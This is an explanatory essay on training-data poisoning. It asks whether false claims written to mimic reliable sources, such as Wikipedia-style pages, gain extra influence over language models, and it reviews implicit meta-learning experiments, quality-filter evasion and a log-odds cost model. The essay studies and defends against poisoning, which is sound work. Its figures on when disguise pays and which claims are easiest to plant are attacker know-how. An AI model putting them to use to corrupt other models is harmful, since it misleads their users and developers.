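# Can planted claims gain influence over language models by imitating reliable sources?

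## What it means for a model to trust a source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from text that developers collect from the internet. That text includes encyclopedia articles, but also rumours, jokes and deliberate falsehoods. Some experiments suggest that a model can learn to absorb more from the kinds of document that have proved accurate, which researchers loosely describe as trusting a source. If so, people who want a model to repeat a falsehood might be more likely to succeed if they make their text resemble those documents.

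Krasheninnikov gives an example in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, a July 2024 thread about a paper with the same title. Suppose a model's training data include a Wikipedia page with the sentence "bgn means Charles Darwin" and a post on 4chan, an anonymous internet forum, with the sentence "qwe means Marie Curie". Both words are new to the model. A person would probably rely more on the Wikipedia definition, and according to the thread, a model may too. Now suppose someone unconnected with Wikipedia wants models to give a false meaning for another new word, "zud", and publishes the false definition on a page with the neutral tone, section headings and reference list of a Wikipedia article. Does the model absorb that definition more thoroughly than it would have from a forum post?

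The false definition of "zud" is a *planted claim*, a false statement that someone places in text hoping that a model will train on it or read it. The tone, headings and references are *reliability cues*, features of a document that correlate with accuracy in the training data. A web address, a named institution or an explicit label can also be a cue. The third writer is an *imitator*, someone who gives a planted claim the reliability cues of a trustworthy source.

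### Learning by predicting the next word

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word). Training compares the model's predictions on real documents with the words that actually follow, then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make those words more probable. After a training pass over the Wikipedia page, the model assigns "Charles" a higher probability of following "bgn means" than it did before.

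Nothing in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about a model's statements about itself, since the model is trained to predict the next word in human documents, not to be accurate. But learning true information can improve prediction. If "bgn" really does mean Darwin, other documents about bgn will mention finches and the *Beagle*, and a model that has learned the definition will predict those documents better. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) start from the same idea, noting that knowing what is in a Wikipedia article probably helps in predicting a wide variety of text, more than knowing what is in a 4chan post. So a model trained only to predict text could benefit from distinguishing good sources from bad ones.

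Developers train language models in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *pre-training* as the stage in which a model learns from billions or trillions of examples, producing a "base model" with broad general knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes both as training, in which a model processes some data to predict other data. This simplifies some kinds of fine-tuning. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that when developers train a model on people's ratings of its outputs, the ratings can reward things other than predicting the next word correctly.

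The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence because researchers often use fine-tuning as a stand-in for pre-training. A page on the open web would most naturally reach a model through pre-training, but pre-training is expensive, so they fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand documents instead. Berglund and colleagues list as a limitation that their fine-tuning sets are small and artificial. They note that a larger, more varied set could make a fact either harder to retrieve or easier to absorb.

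*Data poisoning* is adding text to training data in order to change what the trained model says or does. An attacker may want the model to produce gibberish, or to misbehave when a particular phrase appears, and neither requires false claims. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that controlling 0.1% of the pre-training data is enough to instil specific behaviours of this sort. Planting claims is the kind of poisoning meant to change what a model treats as fact.

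### A document in training and a document in the prompt

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed. A user then types a *prompt*, and the model continues from it. The prompt may contain whole documents, such as search results that the software has fetched, and the model can draw on them directly. Text in the prompt is *in context*, and it affects the current answer without changing the weights. A training document does change the weights, but the model no longer has the document itself when it answers a question.

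An experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows how much harder the second route is. They invented seven chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, answers every question in German. If the prompt says to answer in German, a model need only follow that instruction. Berglund and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots and then asked it to respond as each of them, with no description in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% before fine-tuning, a gap they attributed to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, the figure rose to 17%. Recalling a description was much easier for the model than acting on it. They also noticed that a model fine-tuned on a sentence of the form "X is the mayor of Y", about an invented town, could not supply the name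 when asked who the town's mayor was.

A claim can appear many times in the training data and still have little effect on a model's answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that a model *internalizes* a document when it later treats the content as true while answering related questions, without the document in front of it. Their example is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". A model that has internalized it sends a traveller looking for the tower to Rome, while a model that can recite it but still gives directions to Paris has only memorized it. Internalizing comes in degrees, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that they measure it through several tasks without formally defining it. A common measure is the *belief rate*, the share of a model's answers that treat the claim as true. It can be calculated without settling whether language models have beliefs at all, which philosophers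 still dispute. *Are language models rational?* argues that the answer may differ between models trained on text alone and models with further fine-tuning.

With that measure it is possible to say exactly what an imitator would gain. *Amplification* is the extra effect that a planted claim has because it carries a reliability cue:

$$\text{amplification} = B_{\text{cue}} - B_{\text{plain}}$$

Here $B_{\text{cue}}$ is the belief rate after training on the claim with the cue, and $B_{\text{plain}}$ is the belief rate after training on the same claim without it. In a hypothetical example, if a model gives the false meaning of "zud" in 45% of its answers after training on encyclopedia-style pages and in 30% after training on the same number of forum posts, amplification is 15 percentage points. A high belief rate alone does not show amplification, because it may result from repetition of the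 claim or from the fact that the model had learned nothing that contradicted it.

### Three meanings of "trust"

People who say that a model trusts a source can mean at least three different things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

One meaning is that the model *tells sources apart*. Predicting text well more or less requires this, since an encyclopedia and a fan-fiction site continue the same opening in different ways. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a toy example of an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents, in which each writer draws on one set of propositions, on another set, or on both. A small network trained on all of them made claims about the toy world that were inconsistent from one sample to the next. It had still learned a good deal about which propositions go together, and so about who tends to write what, without favoring any writer.

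Another meaning is that the model *learns more from one source than from another during training*, so a claim's source changes how strong its lasting effect is. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the term *implicit meta-learning* for the process by which ordinary training changes how much a model learns from later documents, depending on features such as a source label. Their evidence comes from an experiment with two arbitrary labels, one of which accompanied accurate definitions, and they say they have shown the effect only on toy datasets.

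In the remaining sense, trusting a source means that the model *follows one source in the prompt over another*, without any change to its weights. For example, when a newspaper and an anonymous user disagree, the model's answer follows the newspaper. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues moved their definitions from the training data to the prompt, the model could use them to answer, but implicit meta-learning disappeared, as they had expected.

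The sources a model says are reliable are not always the ones it follows. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction. Every model tested could correctly state which sources were better. Yet when the prompt contained a single untrustworthy document that answered the question, along with an instruction to disregard unreliable material, all of them went wrong more than 35% of the time, and most copied the bad answer almost always. They did much better when a reliable document in the same prompt contradicted the bad one, so their knowledge of which sources were better had some effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compared which of two sources a model named as more credible with which one it followed when the two conflicted. In 38 of 195 combinations of model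 and source pair, the stated and actual preferences pointed in significantly opposite directions.

Both comparisons tested how models responded to a prompt while their weights stayed fixed, so neither shows whether a source label affects learning. Conversely, a model may have learned more from one source without having any easily readable record of that source when it answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to identify, from a model's internal activity while it answered a question, which label the relevant definition had carried in training. In their standard set-up, a simple classifier could not do this, even though the labels had affected what the model learned.

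Some results are hard to classify. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting chatbot descriptions from two invented news outlets, and the model mostly recalled the version from whichever outlet had been right more often about other chatbots. It may have learned less from the less reliable outlet, or it may just as easily have stored both versions and reproduced the one from the more reliable outlet. A planted claim that imitated the more reliable outlet would gain influence either way, but only the first explanation is a clear case of learning more from a trusted source.

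### Getting into the data and counting for more once there

Looking credible can help a planted claim get into a model's training data. Before training, developers remove duplicates and harmful material from the pages they collect, and many now use *quality classifiers* to decide which of the rest to keep. Typically, a large language model scores a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce those scores. Developers then keep the pages that the smaller model scores above a threshold, often 3.

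Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone changes such scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. Average scores rose under all three classifiers. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used training set, raised its average from 1.19 to 1.49. At a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed even though their originals had scored 2 or lower. Some of the rise may be deserved, since a tidier page can teach better, and the rewrite may have altered content despite the instructions. But when students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a large language model's, which suggests that the classifiers are trained on generous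 scores.

Deliberately poisoned text can do well by this standard. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran a quality classifier on Poison Fountain, a corpus of poisoned text, and found that 42.6% of it scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages. But a different classifier rated all the poisoned texts in *Winter Soldier* (2025), which their designers had made no effort to disguise, as low quality. These results seem consistent with filters that respond to how a text reads and very little to whether it is true.

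Getting past a filter is an advantage, but it is different from amplification. Suppose an imitator publishes 1,000 pages about "zud", and a filter would keep 100 of them if they were written plainly and 400 if they were written like encyclopedia entries. A model trained on the 400 may well give the false meaning more often than one trained on the 100, because its training data contained four times as many copies. To test for amplification, an experimenter has to put equal numbers of plain and disguised pages into the training data and see whether the answers still differ. The puzzle about the third writer is whether a page's look makes it count for more once it is in the data.

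### Protection or lever

The idea that models weight their sources leads to two opposing expectations, both of which Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise in their paper's statement on wider impact.

The hopeful view is that source-weighting protects models against poisoning. Much false text comes from unreliable sources and has features typical of those sources. A model that has learned to give such text less weight will pick up fewer falsehoods than one that weights all text equally, even if nobody checks the individual claims. Developers might strengthen this effect by teaching a model which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this could be "hugely useful in the fight against misinformation".

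The worried view starts from the same mechanism. The model responds to a cue that is only correlated with accuracy, and an imitator can supply that cue. According to Krasheninnikov's thread, text need only *seem* useful, for instance by sharing features with data that was useful in the past. A model that weights its sources might therefore give a disguised page the same extra influence it gives honest sources, whereas a model that learned equally from every source would give the page no advantage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues add that this could happen without an imitator, if a conspiracy theory or common misunderstanding is so widespread that its repetitions seem to consistently support one another.

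Both views could be right about the same model. Most planted claims might influence it less, while the few that imitate reliable sources well might influence it more. The overall effect would then depend on how many claims imitate reliable sources and how well they do it.

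## The case for and against imitation in theory

The worry about disguised pages depends on five premises:

1. Models detect reliability cues.
2. The cues change how much a model internalizes from a document.
3. An imitator can copy the cues at a bearable cost.
4. A copied cue carries the same weight as a genuine one.
5. The planted claims do not quickly discredit the cue.

Together, these premises imply amplification, so anyone who doubts that conclusion has to reject or weaken at least one of them. Each is open to some objection.

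### Objections to the premises

Detection is the easiest premise to defend. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned language models on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always stood next to the right option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the wrong ones. When they moved the high tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of the questions in a common-sense test, compared with 12% to 16% for models that had never seen the tags in training. The nonsense word "Florp" worked as well as "Reward". The effect depended on how reliably the tag had marked the right answer during training. On another set of questions, a model followed a misplaced tag 5% of the time if the tag had marked the right answer in half of the training questions, and 95% of the time if it had done so in all of them.

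Real pages have no marker of accuracy as clear as the tag. A neutral tone or a reference list correlates only weakly with accuracy. It also correlates with a page's subject and length, so a model could learn the style without connecting it to accuracy. Even when the tag was right 95% of the time, the models that Jia and Wu tested differed in how strongly they followed it.

Their tag was also in the prompt when the model answered, so the experiment cannot show that a cue changes what a model internalizes. The evidence for that comes mainly from the two-label experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found that labels affected learning more when they predicted accuracy better. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as the model inferring a source's reliability from how well its statements fit the rest of the training data. The effect may still not matter on the open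 web, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small and used one-line definitions and short questions as training documents.

Copying a reliable source's cues only helps if the text reaches the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that public discussion areas on web pages are one possible route, and it introduces an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. Style is easy to copy, since a language model can rewrite pages in bulk to look like Wikipedia, but the easiest cues to copy may influence a model the least. Publishing at an encyclopedia's web address is harder than copying its tone because the text has to get past the editors, and a comment posted under a newspaper article still reads like a comment.

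A copy also may not work as well as the original. A model may respond to a combination of features, including tone, layout, subject and agreement with other pages, so a page that copies only the tone might gain very little influence. Jia and Wu found that a model they had trained on "Reward" tags also followed quality labels 80% of the time and star ratings 91% of the time, although neither had appeared in its fine-tuning. An inexact copy therefore kept most of its influence. But when an explicit "(Correct answer)" tag appeared next to the right option, the same kind of model followed a misplaced reward tag only 14% of the time, so a copied cue may have much less influence when a stronger cue contradicts it.

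The objection to the last premise is that imitation undermines itself. Each false document that carries a cue makes the cue a worse guide to accuracy, so a language model that tracks accuracy should give the cue less weight. The effect surely runs in this direction, but whether it is large enough to matter depends on the numbers, as a simple mathematical model helps to show.

### Counting documents as evidence

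Imagine an idealized learner that wants to know whether a claim is true and treats every document that addresses the claim as an independent witness. Some witnesses are more reliable than others, so the learner should not just count heads. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best rule is a weighted vote, a result that Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, extend. If a source is right with probability $r$, each of its documents gets the weight

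$$w = \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The learner adds this weight to the log-odds of the claim if the document supports it and subtracts it if the document denies it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero because its documents provide no evidence either way. The rule is optimal if the sources err independently and if the claim and its denial are equally probable before the learner reads any documents.

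Now take an invented collection of 100,000 documents. Of these, 10,000 carry a reliability cue and are right 95% of the time. The other 90,000 have no cue and are right 60% of the time. The weights are

$$w_{\text{marked}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad w_{\text{unmarked}} = \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41$$

so one marked document counts for as much as about 7.3 unmarked ones. For comparison, consider a learner that is blind to source. It sees 100,000 documents of which 63,500 are right, and it gives each of them the same weight, $\ln(0.635/0.365) \approx 0.55$.

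These three numbers support both the hopeful view and the worried view. A planted claim in an unmarked document has a weight of 0.41 with the source-weighting learner and 0.55 with the blind one, so source-weighting cuts its influence to about 73%. If the document carries the cue, the claim's weight is 2.94 with the source-weighting learner, about 5.3 times the 0.55 it has with the blind one. The reduction is much smaller than the increase, but it applies to every false claim in an unmarked document. Leaving aside what true documents contribute, the two effects cancel when about 6% of planted documents carry the cue, and above that share planted documents as a group have more influence on the source-weighting learner than on the blind one.

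Disguising a document is worthwhile only if a marked document costs less than about 7.3 unmarked ones. Otherwise, the same money would buy more influence if spent on plain text. The relevant cost is per document that ends up in the training data. If a disguised page costs five times as much to produce as a plain page but is four times as likely to pass a quality filter, it costs only 1.25 times as much per page that reaches the training data, far below the break-even point.

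The figure of 7.3 is calculated from the true accuracy of each kind of document, but in practice the learner has to estimate accuracy from a record of past successes and failures. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. With the same accuracies, marked and unmarked documents would have weights of 0.45 and 0.10, and the break-even point would fall to 4.5, so imitators would have less to gain.

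What happens when imitators spoil the record? Suppose they add 250 marked falsehoods and the learner discovers that every one of them is false. The marked documents now include 9,500 that are right and 750 that are wrong, and their weight falls to

$$\ln\frac{9{,}500}{750} \approx 2.54$$

That is still worth about 6.3 unmarked documents. To bring the cue down to the unmarked level, the number of wrong marked documents would have to reach about 6,300. About 5,800 of those would be planted, which is more than half the original number of marked documents. So as long as imitators are rare, they hardly damage the cue they exploit. A large campaign, or many small ones using the same cue, would wear it down.

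### Contested and uncontested claims

The dilution figures favor the objection because they assume that the learner detects every falsehood. It can detect a falsehood only from other documents.

The same problem arises in crowdsourcing, where many workers label the same items and nobody has an answer key. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a common solution, which estimates the answers and the workers' reliability together. The method first gives all workers equal weight and averages their values for each item. It then gives more weight to workers whose values are close to those averages, recalculates the averages with the new weights, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. But if only one worker has rated an item, the average is that worker's own value, so the worker's measured error on the item is zero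 even if the value is wrong.

Similarly, a planted definition of "zud" is *uncontested* if no other document mentions the word or anything that follows from its meaning. Even ten thousand uncontested falsehoods would not lower the cue's weight. A *contested* claim is one that other documents contradict. The contradiction can expose the falsehood and so lower the cue's weight. The contradicting documents may also carry the cue themselves, in which case they have the same weight as the planted one.

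The table shows how much this matters in the invented collection. It gives the probability that the learner assigns to a false claim when one planted document supports it and varying numbers of genuine marked documents oppose it. Each row starts from even odds.

| Genuine marked documents against the claim | Source-weighting learner, plain planted document | Source-weighting learner, disguised planted document | Learner blind to source |
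|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 95% | 64% |
| 1 | 7% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 25% |

Disguising a planted page as a reliable source adds 35 percentage points when no genuine document opposes its claim. The gain rises to 43 points when one genuine document opposes the claim, because the disguised page can cancel out that document and a plain page cannot. With two genuine documents opposing the claim, the gain falls below 5 points.

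Comparing the disguised page with the last column helps show whether source-weighting protects a learner overall. When nothing contradicts the disguised falsehood, the source-weighting learner does much worse than the blind one. When one genuine marked document contradicts it, the two learners do equally well. With two or more, the source-weighting learner does far better, even though the imitator has copied the cue perfectly, because the genuine documents get the same extra weight and outnumber the fake.

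This depends on which documents contradict the planted claim. Suppose seven documents tell the truth about a subject and none of them carries the cue. Their combined weight is about 2.84, so a single disguised page slightly outweighs them all. The blind learner would weight all eight documents equally and assign the truth a probability of about 97%. The model thus predicts that imitation is most dangerous where reliable sources have written little, such as on a new word, an obscure person or a recent event. It would be less dangerous for a false date for the French Revolution, which many encyclopedias would contradict.

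The nearest evidence on this point also comes from crowdsourcing. Fang and colleagues note that most methods that weight workers by reliability assume the workers are honest and make only random errors. In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) simulated what happens when some workers are malicious. Those who simply contradicted the apparent right answer had little effect, because the method gave them very low weight, but those who were first rated as reliable could then change answers. When 27% of the workers used this second strategy, they changed the estimated answers for nearly half of a set of face photographs with about eight honest labels each. In a set of tweets with 20 honest labels each, the same share of malicious workers changed no more than about 2% of the answers.

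That fits the idea that honest coverage protects a claim, but the number of honest labels cannot be the whole explanation. A third collection had only three honest labels per item, yet malicious workers changed fewer answers there than in the photograph collection. Agreement among the honest workers probably mattered too. The setting also differs from that of a language model, since people were choosing between two labels and the method explicitly estimated their reliability, which next-word training does not do.

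### What keeps a cue informative

If a cue is easy and profitable to copy, one might expect people to copy it until it is no longer informative. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained when this happens, using the example of employers who judge applicants by their education when applicants choose how much education to get. He argued that education separates able workers from less able ones only if getting it takes the able ones less money, time or effort. If it takes everyone the same amount, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

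Spence's example has two groups of workers, one with a productivity of 1 and the other with a productivity of 2. An amount $y$ of education costs the first group $y$ and the second group $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some level $y^*$, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip the education if $2 - y^* < 1$, and the more productive workers get it if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when $y^*$ is between 1 and 2, and the employer's assumption that educated workers are more productive then turns out to be correct. But suppose $y^*$ is 1.5 and the cost of education for the first group falls to that of the second. Everyone now does better by getting it, since $2 - 0.75 > 1$. The employer finds that many educated workers have a productivity of only 1, and stops paying a premium.

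An encyclopedic style seems to have gone through something like this change. Writing that way used to take practice, and people who took the trouble probably tended to check their facts too. With a language model to do the rewriting, a liar can produce the style about as easily as an honest writer can. Other cues are still harder for a liar to produce, as Spence's theory requires. For example, a falsehood is harder to publish than a fact in an encyclopedia whose editors remove false statements. A publisher's name can work in a similar way, because a publisher that expects to stay in business has a reputation to lose. Spence deliberately set reputation aside and studied people who enter a market too rarely to build one. Someone who puts up a few pages and disappears is in the same position.

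The theory also requires feedback. Spence's employer hires people, sees how productive they are and revises the pay offer for the next round. In training, the only comparable feedback comes from other documents, and there is none for an uncontested claim. This feedback also stops when training ends, so a model that learned from older text to associate a formal style with accuracy will keep that association after imitators have made it false, at least until developers retrain it on newer text.

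Developers can also check sources themselves, by auditing part of the training data. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, analyses when checking is worthwhile, using examples such as a minor who buys alcohol with a false driver's licence. In his model, a check costs $d$, an undetected impostor costs $l$, and an impostor who is checked gets through with probability $p$. Checking pays only if impostors make up more than

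$$\frac{d}{l(1-p)}$$

of the people who display the signal. If a check costs 1 unit, a missed impostor costs 50 and checks catch 80% of impostors, this threshold is 2.5%. The 250 planted documents in the earlier example make up about 2.4% of all marked documents, so with these costs nobody would bother to look for them.

If impostors become more common than that threshold, checking begins and discourages some of them. When it makes sense to check some people but not all, the share of impostors settles at the threshold. That share then depends on how much the checker stands to lose and the resources a check takes, not on how much the impostors have to gain. Applied to training data, this suggests that the way to reduce imitation is to make audits more accurate or less resource-intensive, and that a low level of imitation would still persist. But if checks often fail and the prize is large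 enough, imitation can become common even though everyone is checked. Fearon's impostors are also penalized when they are caught, while an anonymous author of web pages may lose only the page.

### How real training differs from the model

The log-odds calculation assumes that documents are independent, but web pages copy from one another. Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only "truly restrictive" assumption behind the weighted vote. Seven pages that repeat the same press release provide only as much evidence as one, so a learner that adds up their weights will be too confident. The same is true of 250 pages by one imitator and of a hundred honest pages that all rely on one encyclopedia entry. A learner that recognized copies could discount them. Only experiments can settle how much false documents gain by agreeing with one another in actual training.

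Fang and colleagues tested two defences against crowdsourcing workers who have gained too much weight, and both reduced errors substantially. One divides the workers who rated an item into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages, so that a few heavily weighted liars can distort only the averages of their own groups. The other estimates how strongly each worker influences the answers and removes those who look malicious. Ordinary next-word training has no equivalent of either defence, so a developer who wanted one would have to build it in or apply it when choosing the data.

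Training also differs from the idealized learner in its method. The learner calculates probabilities from evidence, which is called Bayesian updating, while training makes small adjustments to a network's parameters, which is called gradient descent. The two methods can give different results even in simple cases. The formula gives a negative weight to a source that is usually wrong, so its statements should make the learner believe the opposite. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model still learned a little from definitions with the label that had always accompanied false ones. They suggest that this happened simply because the new word and the name appeared side by side.

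Unlike the idealized learner, a neural network may also reach different conclusions depending on the order of the documents, because later training can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of models that go on training on corrupted text, found that false statements moved probability from correct answers to incorrect ones without making the models more uncertain in general. The falsehoods could do this without dominating the data, and even if they were few compared with the original training data, as long as they recurred often enough to push the updates away from what the model had learned before. A planted claim that arrives late might therefore have more influence than the number of documents containing it would suggest, whether or not it imitates a reliable source.

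The figure of 7.3 therefore applies to an invented collection and an ideal learner, and a trained model could weight its sources much less sharply. A model with weights halfway between those of the blind and ideal learners would give a marked document a weight of about 1.75 and an unmarked one about 0.48. Disguise would then be worthwhile only if a marked document took fewer resources than about 3.6 unmarked ones, and it would add 23 percentage points to an uncontested claim instead of 35. Such a model would also have only half the ideal learner's protection against undisguised falsehoods, which would keep about 87% of the influence they have on a blind learner.

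## Experiments with artificial reliability labels

An ideal learner weights its sources by definition. The first experiments to test whether a trained network does anything similar used labels that the researchers had made up. Such a label means nothing to a model before training, so any influence it has must come from the training documents in which it appeared.

A group led from the University of Cambridge first presented the idea at a workshop in 2023, in *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account that October in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, and the peer-reviewed version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024. The group's early names for the effect all contained "out-of-context". Krasheninnikov and colleagues recall that many people found this confusing,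 so the 2024 paper calls the effect implicit meta-learning.

### Four thousand people under new names

Krasheninnikov and colleagues took 2,000 popular men and 2,000 popular women from a database of notable people and wrote six questions about each, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They then replaced each name with a random five-character alias, so that "When was Cleopatra born?" became something like "When was xyz born?" (the paper shortens the aliases to three letters in its examples). They also replaced years before 1900 with centuries and twentieth-century years with decades, because an exact birthday would identify a person almost as well as a name.

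A second kind of document identifies the person an alias stands for. Each of these "definitions" consists of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag is a random string of six characters used in place of a word like "define". There are two tags, both meaningless until the first stage of training makes one the *trusted tag* and the other the *distrusted tag*.

The main model was the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an openly available language model. In the 2023 set-up, the first stage of fine-tuning covered 2,800 of the people. For 1,000 of them, the training data had a definition with the trusted tag, which always named the person the questions were about. For another 1,000, the definition had the distrusted tag and always named somebody else. The remaining 800 had no definitions and served as a comparison group. The model trained on five questions and answers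 about each person, and the experimenters kept a sixth for testing. Definitions and questions were separate documents, and the experimenters never put two documents in one training example, so the model could not answer a question by copying from a definition in the same example.

The second stage used 800 new people, 400 for each tag, and contained only definitions. It included no questions or answers about these people, so the tag was the only hint about whether to rely on a definition.

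For example, the alias "bgn" first appears in the second stage. Before that stage, a model asked what bgn did for a living may answer "king", a sensible guess because the data contain many royals. After training on the trusted tag followed by "bgn Darwin", it answers "scientist". Another new alias, "qwe", appears with the distrusted tag followed by "qwe Curie". After training on that text, the model still answers that qwe was a king.

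Krasheninnikov and colleagues use these two aliases to illustrate an idealized version of the pattern. In the actual results, the model answered correctly more often for aliases with the trusted tag, but the difference was one of degree. The 2024 paper plots the difference as curves over 20 repetitions, each with fresh aliases, fresh tags and a new division of the people, and describes it as "small but significant". The difference may be small partly because some questions are easy to guess. Even for aliases the model had never seen, accuracy was well above zero, since a question about gender has few possible answers.

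In a more direct test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model "What is the name of bgn?" and three similar questions, none of which had appeared in training. The trusted tag again led to more correct answers, and they report that the gap between the tags was substantially larger than before. Within each stage, the model became equally good at predicting the text of definitions with either tag, so the tags affected how much it used the definitions when answering questions rather than how easily it memorized them.

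### Why the second stage resembles planting

The experimenters count every definition in the second stage as true because their test questions about bgn are questions about Darwin. But if they had privately decided that bgn was Mozart, the training documents and the resulting model would have been exactly the same. The model would still have called bgn a scientist, and the trusted tag would still have made it do so more often. The second stage therefore shows what happens to an uncontested planted claim when its author has copied the label of a source with a perfect record.

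The second stage also resembles planting in that nothing in it rewards the model for treating the two tags differently. In the first stage, using trusted definitions helps the model predict the training answers, so training encourages it to learn from them. The second stage has no answers to predict, and the model could reduce its errors just as well by memorizing all the definitions and using none of them. It still absorbed more from the trusted ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this meta-learning because the first stage had changed how the model learned from later documents. Why this happens is still unsettled.

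But the gap between the two tags is not the same as amplification, because a definition with the distrusted tag is not a plain claim. Its label has a record of being wrong. The gap has two parts:

$$B_{\text{trusted}} - B_{\text{distrusted}} = (B_{\text{trusted}} - B_{\text{plain}}) + (B_{\text{plain}} - B_{\text{distrusted}})$$

Each $B$ is a belief rate. The first bracket is amplification, and the second is the penalty for a bad label. Even a large gap could come entirely from the penalty, and then an imitator would gain nothing over someone who published the same claim without a label.

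### A bonus for the good label or a penalty for the bad one

A comparison in the 2024 paper helps to separate the two parts. In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave the model definitions with a third tag that it had never seen. If the trusted tag provides a bonus, the model should internalize these definitions better than those with the untrusted tag but less well than those with the trusted one. On the direct questions about names, however, it internalized them better than definitions with the trusted tag. The researchers write that they are unsure why.

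Taken at face value, this means that amplification was negative on those questions. As an invented example, suppose the model gave the defined name in 45% of its answers for the unknown tag, 40% for the trusted tag and 30% for the distrusted tag. The 10-point gap between trusted and distrusted would combine a penalty of 15 points with an amplification of minus 5. The model would have learned to discount text that resembled its unreliable source, but not to give extra weight to text that resembled its reliable one.

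That would reduce the worry about imitators but not remove it. Experimenters can use random strings to give a document a label the model has never seen, but a web page always resembles some familiar kind of source, such as a forum post, a shop or a newspaper. If a planted claim would otherwise have looked like a forum post, and forum posts have a poor record, then rewriting it as an encyclopedia entry gains influence just by avoiding the penalty. The benefit of the disguise then depends on what the author would have written otherwise.

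The result also depends on the order of training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a version in which they mixed the documents from both stages and trained on them all at once. The gap between the trusted and distrusted tags was about as large as before, but the trusted tag now did better than the third tag. In this version the third tag wasn't new, since it appeared from the beginning of training. But it was never attached to an alias that also appeared in questions, so the model had no evidence about its accuracy.

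Joint training is closer to pre-training, which also mixes documents of many kinds, and its results on direct questions about names suggest that the trusted label amplifies a claim's influence. The two-stage version, which gives no sign of amplification on those questions, is more like a developer training a finished model further on newer text. It is also the best-controlled version, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer it as evidence for their effect because in joint training the two sets of documents may influence each other in ways that nobody has traced.

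### When the trusted label is sometimes wrong

Because a tag that is always right is an unrealistically good cue, Krasheninnikov and colleagues added two groups to the first stage: aliases whose definitions had the trusted tag but named the wrong person, and aliases whose definitions had the distrusted tag but named the right one. They then varied how often the tags were correct. At 95%, for example, 95% of the definitions with the trusted tag were true and 95% of those with the distrusted tag were false.

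At 50% reliability, neither tag predicts whether a definition is true, and the model ignored both. It still learned more from true definitions than from false ones, presumably because the true ones agreed with the questions and answers about the same alias. As the tags became more reliable, the gap between their effects grew. At 95%, the tag mattered more than whether the definition was true. When asked "Who is xyz?", the model gave the defined name more often for a *false* definition with the trusted tag than for a *true* definition with the distrusted tag.

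This is the closest these experiments come to measuring imitation. The false definitions with the trusted tag conflict with other documents in the training data, but they carry the label of a source that is nearly always right. They were still more influential than accurate statements from a source with a bad record. One false document for every 19 true ones was too few to discredit the label, so the objection that imitation undermines itself did not hold at that rate. If a tag starts with 1,000 true definitions, adding about 53 false ones lowers its accuracy to 95%, and lowering it to 50% takes 1,000. The ideal learner in the earlier calculation also kept most of its trust in a cue as long as false documents carrying it were rare.

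The comparison is limited because it sets the best label against the worst, so it includes the penalty for the distrusted tag as well as any bonus for the trusted one. A source that is wrong 95% of the time is also an odd benchmark, as even a poor website usually gets most ordinary facts right. A falsehood with the trusted tag might not have influenced the model more than a true statement with no tag.

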